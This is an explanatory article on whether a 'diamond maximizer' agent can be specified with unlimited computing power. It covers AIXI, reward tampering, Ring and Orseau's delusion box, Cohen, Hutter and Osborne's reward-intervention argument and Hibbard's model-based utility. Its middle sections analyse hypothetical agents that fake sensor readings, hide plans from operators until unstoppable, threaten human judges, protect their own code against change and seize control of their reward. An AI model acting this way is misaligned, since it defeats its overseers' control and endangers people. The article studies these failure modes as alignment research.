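# Can a diamond maximizer be specified, even with unlimited computing power?

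## The task: a program that makes as much diamond as possible

A diamond maximizer is a hypothetical agent that would create roughly as much diamond in the real world as physics allows any agent to create. An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the task of describing such a program, which may use any amount of computing power. The article appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles about mathematics and AI. The task is an exercise in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and not a plan for a machine. No one has yet published an answer that researchers accept.

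Because the diamond problem assumes unlimited computing power, it requires only an unbounded solution, meaning a fully stated program that would solve the problem if computing power were no obstacle. For example, a programmer can write a short program that would open any ordinary encrypted file by trying every possible key, although no real computer would finish running it.

The computer is imaginary. Yudkowsky guesses in *Unphysically large finite computer* that clever engineering might get 10^100 computations out of our universe, while 10^(10^100) would require getting around proton decay and the second law of thermodynamics. For most purposes, a machine of the larger size is as good as a hypercomputer, an imaginary computer with no practical limit on speed or memory. In the strict sense Yudkowsky uses in *Hypercomputer*, a hypercomputer can also answer questions that no finite computer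 can, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running.

### Why diamond

If a programmer tried to write an agent that promotes human welfare and it went wrong, there would be two possible explanations. The programmer may have described welfare badly, which is likely, since people value many things and disagree about them. Or the programmer may not know how to give an agent any goal about the outside world, however simple. Making diamond the goal rules out the first explanation, because chemists can define diamond in a sentence.

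An agent that searches hard for the highest score may reach it in a way the goal's author never considered. For example, a program told to maximize the number of smiling faces in photographs might print copies of one photograph forever. Alignment researchers call this an unforeseen maximum, and Yudkowsky expects that a precise definition of diamond would also, in theory, avoid this problem. Paperclips, the usual example of a pointless goal, would be a worse choice because they are harder to define. It is unclear, for instance, whether a bent wire too small to hold paper counts as a paperclip.

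### What counts as diamond

In the 2015 definition, the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. A covalent bond is one in which atoms share electrons. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, whatever its number of neutrons. The goal then applies to a whole history of the universe, from beginning to end:

score of a history = the sum, over all carbon atoms, of the time each one spends bonded to exactly four others.

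One carat is 0.2 grams, according to the gem laboratory GIA. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10^23 atoms, so a one-carat diamond contains about 10^22 and adds 10^22 atom-years to the score for each year it lasts. Ten of these diamonds lasting one year add as much as one lasting ten years. Even a large amount of diamond would add very little if it existed only on the last day of the universe, so an agent with this goal has reason to start early and to protect what it has made.

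"Time" here means time on a clock that travels with the atom, which Yudkowsky calls the Minkowskian interval. Because of relativity, a stone moving at 87 percent of the speed of light would add about half as much to the score per year of our time as a stone at rest. If the universe lasts forever, many histories might have infinite scores under this formula, and the agent could not rank them. Counting only up to some very distant date would fix this.

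Atoms on the surface of a diamond have fewer than four carbon neighbours, so they score nothing under the definition. This hardly matters in a one-carat stone. If the stone is a cube a little under four millimetres wide, about one atom in seven million lies on the surface. In a crystal five nanometres across, the share is about a tenth. The definition therefore favours large stones over diamond dust, and few people would object to that.

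Under the literal definition, a tank of neopentane contains diamond. Neopentane is a simple hydrocarbon, a gas at room temperature, and each molecule has a central carbon atom bonded to four others. But only the central one of these five carbon atoms counts toward the score, and the molecule also needs twelve hydrogen atoms. A gram of neopentane therefore scores a sixth as much as a gram of diamond, so an agent maximizing the total would have every reason to extract the carbon from the gas and make diamond instead.

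Lonsdaleite is a harder case, because it scores the same as diamond under the definition. In this rare form of carbon, found in meteorites, every interior atom has four carbon neighbours, as in diamond, but the layers stack differently. An agent following the definition might fill the galaxy with lonsdaleite if it were slightly easier to make. Some glassy carbons score almost as high with no crystal order at all. Anyone who wants to exclude these materials can add an equally precise clause about the arrangement of more distant neighbours.

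None of these cases makes the task unworkable. Yudkowsky leaves details such as exactly when two atoms count as bonded to the reader, and accepts any precise definition as long as what scores highest is something we would think of as diamond. Surface atoms and neopentane cause no problem under that condition. Lonsdaleite arguably does, but an extra clause in the definition fixes it.

The published definition once specified carbon atoms bonded to exactly three others. On Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* page, a reader named Malcolm Ocean asked whether the number should be four, and the reply was "Fixed, thanks." Carbon atoms bond to three others in graphite, so a perfect agent with the original definition would have had good reason to turn diamonds into graphite. The definition was precise but described the wrong substance. Anyone with a chemistry textbook could spot the error, and that ease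 of checking is a large part of diamond's appeal as a test goal.

### From a definition to an agent

The scoring rule above is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. The agent does not know for certain what its actions will do, so it tries to make this number as high as it can on average. It works with a set of hypotheses, each a program that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability, assigned before the agent sees any evidence, and its probability then rises or falls with the agent's observations.

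Suppose an agent has found black rock in a hill and gives a prior probability of one half each to the rock being graphite and being shale. Mining the hill would let it make 8 tonnes of diamond if the rock is graphite and none if it is shale, an average of 4 tonnes. Taking carbon from a nearby forest would let it make 5 tonnes either way, so the agent should choose the forest.

Now the agent rubs the rock on paper and sees a grey streak. The probability of a grey streak is 0.9 under the graphite hypothesis and 0.3 under the shale hypothesis. Multiplying each by the hypothesis's prior gives 0.45 and 0.15, and rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.75 and 0.25. Mining is now worth 6 tonnes on average, so the agent should mine.

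Two hypotheses are enough for one hill, but a programmer cannot write out by hand the list for the whole universe. Turing machines provide a way to define that list. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's simplified mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, according to a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are universal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a universal machine executes instructions that encode the behaviour of any other machine, and so can compute whatever the other machine can. "Every possible program" therefore has an exact meaning, and an agent with unlimited computing power can take all of them as its hypotheses. It also needs prior probabilities for them. A common choice halves a program's weight for each extra binary digit, so a program ten digits shorter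 than another starts with 1,024 times its weight. AIXI, an agent introduced in the next section, works along these lines.

The example of the hill made the problem look easier than it is, because the figures of 8 and 5 tonnes came from hypotheses written in English, where "graphite" and "diamond" have known meanings. A Turing machine that correctly predicts the grey streak need not contain anything labelled "graphite". It outputs a string of predicted observations, and it can compute them in any way. The utility function needs a count of carbon atoms, and it is far from obvious where in such a program to look for one.

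An ontology is the set of kinds of things that a model of the world is built from. The definition of diamond uses an ontology of nuclei, protons and electrons, but the agent's best model of the world might consist of quantum fields, or of something no physicist has thought of yet. The problem of ontology identification is how to find the things a goal is about inside a model whose form was not known in advance.

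### Two versions of the problem

Yudkowsky states the problem in a hard version and an easier one. In the hard version, the agent runs on an enormous physical computer inside the world it acts on. It could damage its own hardware, rewrite its program or build other agents to help it, and it needs to keep its goal through all of this. It may also meet other agents that can predict its choices. Vast computing power does not remove these difficulties, since some of what the agent has to reason about may be as large and complicated as the agent itself.

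The easier version is the "unreflective" diamond maximizer. The program runs on a hypercomputer sealed off from the rest of the universe except for incoming observations and outgoing commands. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. No rival agents predict what the program will do. It can neither damage itself nor change its own code, so a designer can ignore every question about how it should think about itself. Yudkowsky considers this version unsolved too, and finds it plausible that ontology identification is the main remaining difficulty.

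In a comment under the problem statement, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested a setting between the two, a world full of hypercomputers that can answer questions about their own behaviour. An agent there would have to reason about machines like itself, but would never run short of computing power. Christiano also doubted that making diamonds is much easier than the problem that researchers really care about.

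Most of the attempts in the following sections concern the sealed computer. A method that fails there has no obvious way to succeed in the hard version, which has the same problem and others.

### Unsolved or impossible

The sources support the claim that nobody knows how to write this program, but not the stronger claim that it is impossible to write. Yudkowsky calls the diamond maximizer an open problem and gives no proof that it has no solution. In a later essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he says he does not claim that any of the difficulties he lists in AI alignment are impossible in principle to solve. He thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. The essay is about alignment in general rather than diamonds, but it would be odd to read a claim of impossibility into his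 earlier discussion of a simpler problem.

Nobody has proved that it is impossible to write a program that makes as much diamond as possible. Computer science does have such proofs for other tasks. For example, Turing proved that no ordinary program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

In a trivial sense, a suitable program exists. Over a fixed stretch of time in our universe, at least one of the sequences of commands the sealed computer could send out leads to as much diamond as any other. A program that simply prints that sequence would be a diamond maximizer, with no hypotheses and no utility function. But the programmer has no way of telling which sequence it is, and the program would be useless in a universe with slightly different physics. Solving the problem requires a program that someone can write down now, together with good reasons to expect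 it to work in a world whose laws its author does not fully know.

### What an answer must contain, and how to test it

A complete answer needs a set of hypotheses wide enough to include a good description of the real world, along with prior probabilities for them and a rule for learning from observation. It also needs a utility function that can calculate how much diamond exists in the world described by whichever hypothesis the agent comes to favour, and a rule for choosing actions by their expected utility. For the hard version, it must also account for the agent being part of the world.

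Each part of the program has to be actual instructions. A program with a line that reads "count the diamonds", but no code that does the counting, is not an answer, even if the rest is correct. Software that runs a diamond press does not qualify either. With enough presses it might make a lot of diamonds, but it doesn't compare using the press with all the other things an agent could do.

Nobody can run a program that needs unlimited computing power, so we have to test it by reasoning about what it would do. We describe a possible world, including its true physics and how much diamond each course of action would produce, and work out which actions the program would choose there. We then compare the result with what the best agent could have done on the same evidence. Bad luck does not count against the program, since an agent that digs where the evidence points has chosen well even if it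 finds only shale. The program fails if, after plenty of chances to learn, it would still pass up most of the diamond within its reach. One world where this happens is enough to show failure, provided the programmers could not have ruled that world out beforehand. Showing that the program succeeds takes much more, because the argument has to cover every world the programmers have reason to take seriously.

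## Rewarding the agent, or scoring what its camera shows

A programmer who cannot find the carbon atoms inside a hypothesis can instead make some of the agent's observations depend on how much diamond there is. The programmer could reward the agent when it makes diamond, or have the program look for diamonds in the images from its camera. Either approach is easy to write down in full, because researchers already have an exact description of an agent that maximizes reward.

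### AIXI's decision rule

That agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in a 2005 book. At each step, AIXI sends out an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward, a number from 0 to 1. The input that delivers these rewards is called the reward channel. AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs that read its actions and output predicted observations, including rewards.

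Write h for the history, meaning every action and observation so far, and |q| for the length of a program q in binary digits. A program is consistent with h if it reads the actions in h and outputs exactly the observations in h. The rule is then:

M(h) = the sum of 2^(−|q|) over all programs q consistent with h

P(o | h, a) = M(h, a, o) / M(h)

V(h, a) = the sum, over all possible observations o, of P(o | h, a) × (the reward in o + the highest V available at the next step)

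AIXI takes the action a with the highest V(h, a).

M(h) is the total weight of all programs that have made no mistakes so far, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. P(o | h, a) is the share of this weight held by programs that predict observation o after action a. V(h, a) is AIXI's expected total reward if it takes action a now and the best available action at every later step, up to some fixed number of steps ahead.

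Suppose a workshop has a press and a furnace, and only two programs are consistent with the history. Both predict a reward of 0.5 if the agent runs the press. If it runs the furnace, the 10-digit program predicts no reward and the 12-digit program predicts a reward of 1. Real descriptions of a workshop would be far longer, but only the two-digit difference matters here. The weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), a ratio of four to one, so the programs have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

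If only one step remains, the press is worth 0.5 and the furnace 0.2, so AIXI runs the press. If ten steps remain, running the press every time yields 5. If the agent tries the furnace first, there is a 0.2 probability that it yields 1 and the agent can keep using it for a total of 10, and a 0.8 probability that it yields nothing and the agent returns to the press for the other nine steps, getting 4.5. The average is 5.6, so AIXI tries the furnace. Whichever program made the wrong prediction then drops out of the sum permanently.

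The agent experimented without being told to. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, explains that AIXI explores when the information is likely to bring more reward later, and stops once it is certain enough. The report also says that AIXI is the best possible agent in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. In a particular workshop, another agent may do better, such as one whose programmer already knew about the furnace.

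AIXI needs a hypercomputer in the strict sense, because it must determine which programs will never finish computing their next output. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than l digits that run for fewer than t steps. If l is 1,000, there are about 10^301 such programs. That is probably too many for any computer that could exist in our universe, but Yudkowsky's unphysically large finite computer could run them all.

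### Paying a reward for diamonds

Suppose the programmer puts a scale at the end of a diamond production line and connects it to the reward channel. The more diamond passes over the scale in a step, the closer the reward is to 1. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about carbon. It tries different actions, learns which ones lead to reward, and is soon making diamonds faster and faster, so it looks like a diamond maximizer to anyone watching.

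But AIXI chooses its actions only to maximize the reward in its observations. Even a hypothesis that describes the production line down to the last atom affects AIXI's choices only through the observations it predicts. Suppose running the line at full speed would bring a reward of 0.6 per step, and leaving an iron bar on the weighing machine would bring 1. Over 1,000 steps, the total reward would be 600 from the diamonds and 1,000 from the iron bar. AIXI would therefore leave the bar on the machine and have no further reason to make diamonds.

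The programmer could replace the weighing machine with an instrument that checks crystal structure with X-rays, and iron bars would no longer produce reward. But the instrument still sends its reading through a wire, and a voltage on the wire produces the same reward whatever caused it. Better instruments make cheating harder without changing what the agent maximizes. Sealing the hypercomputer protects the program but doesn't solve this problem either, because the instrument and most of the wire are outside the seal, where machines the agent controls can reach them.

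The agent can plan to cheat even if it has never cheated before. A program that predicts ordinary electronics well will also predict what happens when someone attaches a battery to the wire. Until the agent has the means to do that, making diamonds may be its best source of reward, so a long record of honest production is weak evidence that the design works. The design fails the test in the previous section, because an agent that can eventually take control of the wire passes up nearly all the diamond it could make.

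If a person replaces the instrument as judge, the agent could still get rewards without making diamonds. Suppose a mineralogist examines each day's stones and presses a button to send the reward. The agent has reason to satisfy the mineralogist only while that is the best way to get rewards. It could pass off a convincing substitute such as moissanite, threaten the mineralogist, or build a robot finger to press the button. The mineralogist could withhold the reward after noticing any of this, so the agent has a reason to hide its plans until nobody can stop it.

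In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay on the risk that AI destroys humanity, AI safety researcher Michael Cohen writes that an agent that asks how its actions affect its rewards may correctly answer that "reward comes from a certain button in a certain office being pressed." *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) treats this kind of short circuit as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. The reward measures diamond production well until something starts to optimize the reward.

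In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discusses why a programmer can't simply tell the agent to make diamond. He asks where the sentence would go in the program that selects actions. AIXI could read "make diamond" through its camera, but it would treat the words as one more observation to predict. Cohen has seen no convincing proposal for turning a sentence into a program that does what the sentence means, but he doesn't think it is impossible.

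### Scoring the camera image

The programmer can move the counter inside the sealed computer, where nothing outside can interfere with the counting. The program then counts the diamonds visible in each camera image and uses that count in place of the reward in AIXI's rule, which is otherwise unchanged.

Suppose the counter never makes a mistake about what an image shows. If the camera has ten million pixels and a stone must cover at least 100 of them to count, the highest possible score for an image is 100,000 stones. A heap of real diamonds in front of the lens could reach that score, but so could a sharp photograph of the heap, which is much easier to make. Even an agent that never considered photographs would have no reason to make more diamonds than fit in the picture, so it would leave most of the universe's carbon unused.

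*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Everitt, Hutter and others, is the successor to their earlier report and distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input. The seal prevents the agent from rewriting the counter, but not from putting a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera.

More sensors would make forgery harder. The program could combine the camera with a scale, a hardness test and an X-ray instrument, and give a high score only when every reading indicates diamond. But the score would still depend only on the digits the program receives, so any device that supplied the right digits would earn the highest score. The agent would fill a vault with diamonds if that were easier than faking every instrument's readings. The programmer would be relying on forgery to remain harder than making diamonds, however capable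 the agent became.

The score could also depend on the agent's own actions, so that an image of diamonds adds nothing to the score if it comes after the agent's command to hold up a photograph. Everitt and Hutter's definitions help show how much this could help. They describe the designer's goal as a function of the states of the world, and the agent's goal as a function of its actions and observations. They measure misalignment as the expected difference between the two, after putting both on the same scale.

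For any history of actions and observations, there is some expected amount of diamond in the real world. An agent that used this figure as its score would be a diamond maximizer once it had learned to predict its observations, so a function of actions and observations could work in principle. But computing the figure requires knowing how the real world turns diamonds, photographs and everything else into camera images. Cohen similarly objects to preprogrammed scores of this kind in the essay on AI risk, because the designers would have to know in advance what every string of actions and observations meant about the world and write that knowledge into the program.

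### The delusion box

Iron bars, batteries and photographs all let the agent control what reaches its inputs. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) represents all such tricks with one imaginary device, the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

Ring and Orseau call the ordinary world the inner environment. It produces an observation, and the box applies a function d: O → O to it, where O is the set of possible observations, then passes the result to the agent. The agent chooses d, because each of its actions has two parts, a command to the inner environment and a program for the box. At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged. An agent that maximizes reward could choose a d that keeps the camera image and replaces the reward with 1. For simplicity, Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot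 read the box's program.

They compare four agents that all weigh hypotheses and choose actions as AIXI does. The agents differ in what they score and in how much weight they give later steps.

| Agent | Score | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation | A fixed number of coming steps, all equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | Each step half as much as the one before |
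| Prediction-seeking | 1 when it predicts its next observation correctly; otherwise 0 | A fixed number of coming steps, all equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total weight of the hypotheses still consistent with its history | Only one step, a fixed distance ahead |

AIXI is a reinforcement-learning agent, meaning one that learns from rewards. Suppose it gives probability p to the existence of a delusion box, and expects an average reward of r per step if a box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is then worth at least p × 1 per step, even if the agent counts on nothing in the case where there is no box. Not using the box is worth at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, which generously assumes full reward whenever there is no box. The agent is therefore certain to use the box when

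p > p × r + 1 − p

p × (2 − r) > 1

p > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or 2/3. It is 1/2 if honest work brings nothing, and about 0.91 if it brings 0.9. These are upper limits, so the agent may switch at a lower probability. For example, if it expected 0.5 from honest work whether or not a box existed, it would do better with the box at any probability above 1/2.

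Under the formula, an agent that already receives nearly the full reward has little to gain from cheating, but it also has little reason to make more diamond. A diamond maximizer's reward therefore has to leave room to rise. If a reward of 1 stands for all the diamond that physics allows, early rewards will be close to zero and the threshold close to one half. The agent can also test whether a box exists, much as it tested the furnace. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident as the argument requires.

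An agent that scores camera images is closer to the goal-seeking agent, because its goal depends only on what it observes. Suppose the goal is to see a certain sequence of images of a full vault. The box can produce the sequence in 3 steps, while filling a real vault takes 10. The value of success halves with every step, so if p is the probability that the box works, using it is worth at least p × 2^(−3), and filling the vault is worth at most 2^(−10). The agent uses the box if p is above 2^(3−10), or 1/128. If filling the vault took 100 steps, p would only have to be above about 6 × 10^(−30).

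Much of this eagerness comes from the agent's impatience. If each step counted 99 percent as much as the one before, the threshold in the ten-step example would be about 0.93. Even this more patient agent would use the box if it were sure it had one, because the images would arrive sooner.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it makes the future easy to predict. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight of hypotheses, so if the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−1000), the agent makes at most about 1,000 errors. But all the hypotheses that contain a delusion box might together weigh 2^(−20), so the agent would need only about 20 errors to become confident that a box exists. It can then set the box to output zeros forever and predict them perfectly.

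The knowledge-seeking agent scores well by ruling out hypotheses. Suppose it starts with eight equally weighted hypotheses that all contain a delusion box but describe different worlds behind it. If the agent sets the box to output zeros, it learns nothing, because all eight hypotheses predict zeros. If it leaves the box alone and runs three experiments that each eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses, only one is left. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent won't consistently use the box, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly.

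This leads them to suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. But such an agent does not solve the diamond problem. It might grow a diamond to see what happens, but it would have just as much reason to burn one, and no reason to make a second if it had learned everything from the first. The agent avoids the box because it seeks information about the world behind the box, and nobody has shown how to protect a goal about carbon in the same way.

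### When the agent's code can change

So far, these agents could not lose anything by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau then place the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. Each action now also includes a proposed new version of the code. The agent can now die, meaning that its code may change so that it no longer pursues its original goal.

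For comparison, they define a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step when its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They then consider a simple case in which a reinforcement-learning agent's code can change only into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output zero. With its original code, the agent can use the box to receive a reward of 1 at every step, but it receives less once the simpleton takes over. The optimal reward agent therefore receives a reward of 1 exactly when its original code is intact, so it behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent.

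In such a world, a reward agent built to make diamonds would devote itself to protecting its code. It could still watch for danger, because its box only has to change the reward and can leave its other observations intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can't see threats while they do. Ring and Orseau expect that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then start using the box. If it found the real goal easier to reach than safety, it might pursue that goal instead. A prediction-seeking agent has to accept some prediction errors whenever it watches for threats.

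If the environment deletes the survival agent's code for one step every time the agent tries a certain action, and then restores it, the agent will eventually stop trying that action for good, even if the action has become harmless. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, which makes it more cautious, but it doesn't turn into a survival agent. Survival alone doesn't guarantee it a high score, because an agent with intact code may still have nothing new to learn.

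Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" and give proofs only where they can. The 2/3 threshold follows from its assumptions by simple algebra. The equivalence with a survival agent covers one special case. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that learning agents will come to behave like the optimal ones. Their analysis covers only agents defined to plan for reward or for another score based on their observations.

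### Agents that must work out what the reward means

AIXI's definition specifies exactly what it maximizes. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that must learn its goal from observations. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Here, let the number be the amount of diamond in existence, as a fraction of the most that physics allows.

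In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen describes two models that explain all of the agent's past rewards equally well. The reward equals the number on the box in the distal model, and the number the camera records in the proximal model. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. The resulting reward of 1 refutes the distal model. No experiment can refute the proximal model in this way, because every reward the agent has received came through the camera.

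The argument that an advanced agent would run this experiment, and then seize control of its reward, has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start with a large bias against the proximal model.
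4. Testing the two models costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out controlling the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win.

A calculation shows how the first four work together. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of only 0.1, honest work earns 0.6 per step under both models, and the test forfeits a full step's reward if the distal model is true. An agent planning 1,000 steps ahead expects 600 from honest work. If it runs the test first, it expects 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 999, or about 639, so it should run the test. An agent planning only 5 steps ahead expects 3 from honest work and 2.66 from testing, so it should not run the test.

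Under the last two assumptions, a small cheat becomes a disaster. An agent that held up a sheet of paper would risk being switched off by its operators, so Cohen expects a capable one to do nothing suspicious until its control of the camera is secure. After that, it could always use more resources to make its reward a little safer, for instance by guarding against a comet. In an article for the news site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. The agent would also be no better at making diamonds, because it would need only a secure camera and a picture of the number 1.

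Each assumption can fail, and Cohen gives examples. An agent that has only ever played chess would probably start with a strong bias against the proximal model, since "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a description of the computer that runs the game. A myopic agent, which plans only a few steps ahead, may decide the test is not worth running. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that avoids the second assumption. These exceptions don't seem very useful for the diamond problem, which calls for an agent that plans over the whole future and acts in the physical world.

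One of the interviewers suggested teaching the agent that the sheet of paper doesn't count. The operators would cover the camera a few times during training and press a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that the proximal model could include a condition that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This condition makes the model more complicated and therefore somewhat less likely at the start. Cohen thought it was worth investigating whether such tricks could make the model so complicated that the agent would ignore it.

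The main reply to Cohen and colleagues is that advanced agents will not necessarily aim for reward. The interviewers raised it by citing an essay by Alex Turner, another alignment researcher. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a training program uses the reward to adjust the agent, and the agent may never form a goal about the reward itself. One interviewer compared this to breeding dogs by always choosing the puppy that does a trick best. After many generations, the dogs may be excellent at the trick without knowing that anyone is selecting them.

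Cohen answers that an agent can't do some tasks well without deliberately pursuing reward. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another must use the score to find out what counts as success in each, and then try to raise it. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to understand where their reward comes from, but a weaker reason to expect them to want it above everything else. A person can know that a drug would feel better than anything else in life and refuse it for that reason. In the essay on AI risk, Cohen replies that people are a poor comparison because many of their desires are innate and did not come from reward.

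This dispute is about agents produced by training, and experiments with them can help settle it. It doesn't apply to AIXI, which chooses actions by their total expected reward, whether or not any diamonds exist.

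## Scoring the agent's learned model of the world

An agent that predicts its camera images well has to keep track of things the camera does not show. If it closes the door of a vault, it needs some record of the stones inside to predict what it will see when the door opens again. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proposed scoring this record instead of the camera images. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the model's internal states.

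Hibbard, a computer scientist, took the idea from human motivation. Hibbard cares whether the family dogs are happy and believes they are resting in the kitchen, though they are out of sight and earshot. Watching a film would change what Hibbard sees but not this belief, because Hibbard knows films are make-believe.

### From observations to hidden states

AIXI weighs every program consistent with its history. Hibbard's agent settles on one program, which may include random steps:

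λ(h) = the program q with the highest P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in the history h, given the actions in h. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. The second factor favours short programs, as in AIXI.

As q runs, it passes through internal states that the agent never observes. Write z for one possible sequence of these states. The utility of a history is then:

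u(h) = the sum, over all z, of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here u_q(h, z) is the score the history would get if the internal states were z, and P(z | h, q) is the probability that they were, given everything the agent has done and seen.

Suppose the only hidden state is the number of stones in a vault, either 1,000 or none, and the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that the vault is full. The camera then shows a heap of stones. If the agent has not touched the camera, the probability might rise to 0.95, for a utility of 950. If the agent has hung a photograph of a heap in front of the lens, it would see a heap whether or not the vault is full, so the probability stays at 0.1 and the utility at 100.

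The agent gains nothing by hanging the photograph, because the history includes the hanging and the agent has learned for itself how stones and photographs produce images.

### A world with three variables

Hibbard tested the idea on paper in a tiny world with three variables, s, r and v, each either 0 or 1. At every step they change as follows:

- s becomes 1 if exactly one of the previous r and v was 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule holds with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 s takes the opposite value.
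- r becomes the previous s.
- v becomes the previous r.

The agent has two inputs, o and p. Normally o shows the environment variable s and p shows v, while r stays hidden. The agent's action sets four switches, a, b, c and d. Switch b turns on a delusion box, which makes o show c and p show d, whatever is happening in the world. Switch a doesn't affect the world and serves as the agent's guess. After a training period, the agent scores 1 whenever its guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed" through either input.

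Unless the 1 percent exception occurs, the world repeats a cycle of seven steps, or stays at zero if all three variables are 0.

| Step | s | r (hidden) | v | Inputs o, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |

Steps 1 and 4 look identical to the agent, but different inputs follow them, so two variables cannot explain the sequence. If the agent turns the box on for a few steps and off again, the cycle usually resumes at the correct position. Something outside the inputs must therefore be storing that position.

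The agent's models are dynamic Bayesian networks, which are lists of variables with a rule, possibly random, for how each depends on the others. Hibbard argues that with enough training the agent will almost certainly learn the right network. In that network, o copies one variable, p copies another, and the phrase in the goal refers to the third. In a later book, Hibbard (2014) used a short Java program to check every rule set as simple as the true one, and only the true one reproduced the cycle.

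With the box off, the agent sees s at every step. Since r takes that value one step later, the agent can always set a correctly and score 1. Hibbard puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99, but under these rules r copies s without error.

If the agent turns the box on for one step, it misses one value of s and predicts it correctly with probability 0.99, which lowers its expected utility by 0.01. If it leaves the box on, exceptions accumulate without the agent seeing them. After a hundred steps its guesses are right about 66 percent of the time, and after five hundred they are practically no better than chance. The agent can make o and p show anything, but neither affects its score, so it leaves the box off.

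### A variable the agent can see

In Hibbard's second example, the agent's goal is to predict a variable that it observes. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then becomes 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. At each step the agent predicts the next value, and scores 1 if it is right.

With the box off, the agent has to guess the first value in each block of four, but then knows the other three. Its average score is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.875. If it turns the box on for good, it never learns the new values. Each guess is then right half the time, so its average score is 0.5.

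However, an agent that knows when each block begins could look once per block, use the box for the other three steps, and still average 0.875. It would gain nothing by using the box, so it has no motive to deceive itself. But it has a reason to look only when the observation would improve its guesses.

### What the agent gains by looking

Hibbard's general argument is that such agents avoid self-deception because they need accurate estimates of the hidden variables to score well, and they must keep observing to get them. This is true in both examples, where the agent scores by guessing correctly. But if the score is a count of diamonds, observing doesn't by itself raise the expected score. If a vault is equally likely to hold 1,000 diamonds or none, its expected count is 500. Opening the door changes the estimate to 1,000 or 0, which still average 500.

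Observing the world helps the agent when it can act on what it learns. Suppose one of two hills contains enough carbon for 8 tonnes of diamond, the other contains none, and there is time to mine only one. Choosing blindly yields 4 tonnes on average, and surveying the hills first yields 8. A diamond maximizer would face choices like this constantly, so it would have good reason to keep its instruments accurate. It would also keep adding diamond to vaults that no camera will ever show, which no agent that scores images would do.

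*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* extends Hibbard's idea, which it calls belief-based rewards. In its example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid and should bring only the diamonds to a goal area. It sees four nearby squares and can stick pictures of diamonds on its lens, but trying to add a fifth picture makes them all come off. An agent rewarded for what it sees would cover the lens and walk to the goal area. But tracking the real diamonds helps a model trained to predict future images, because the agent may clear the lens and see them again.

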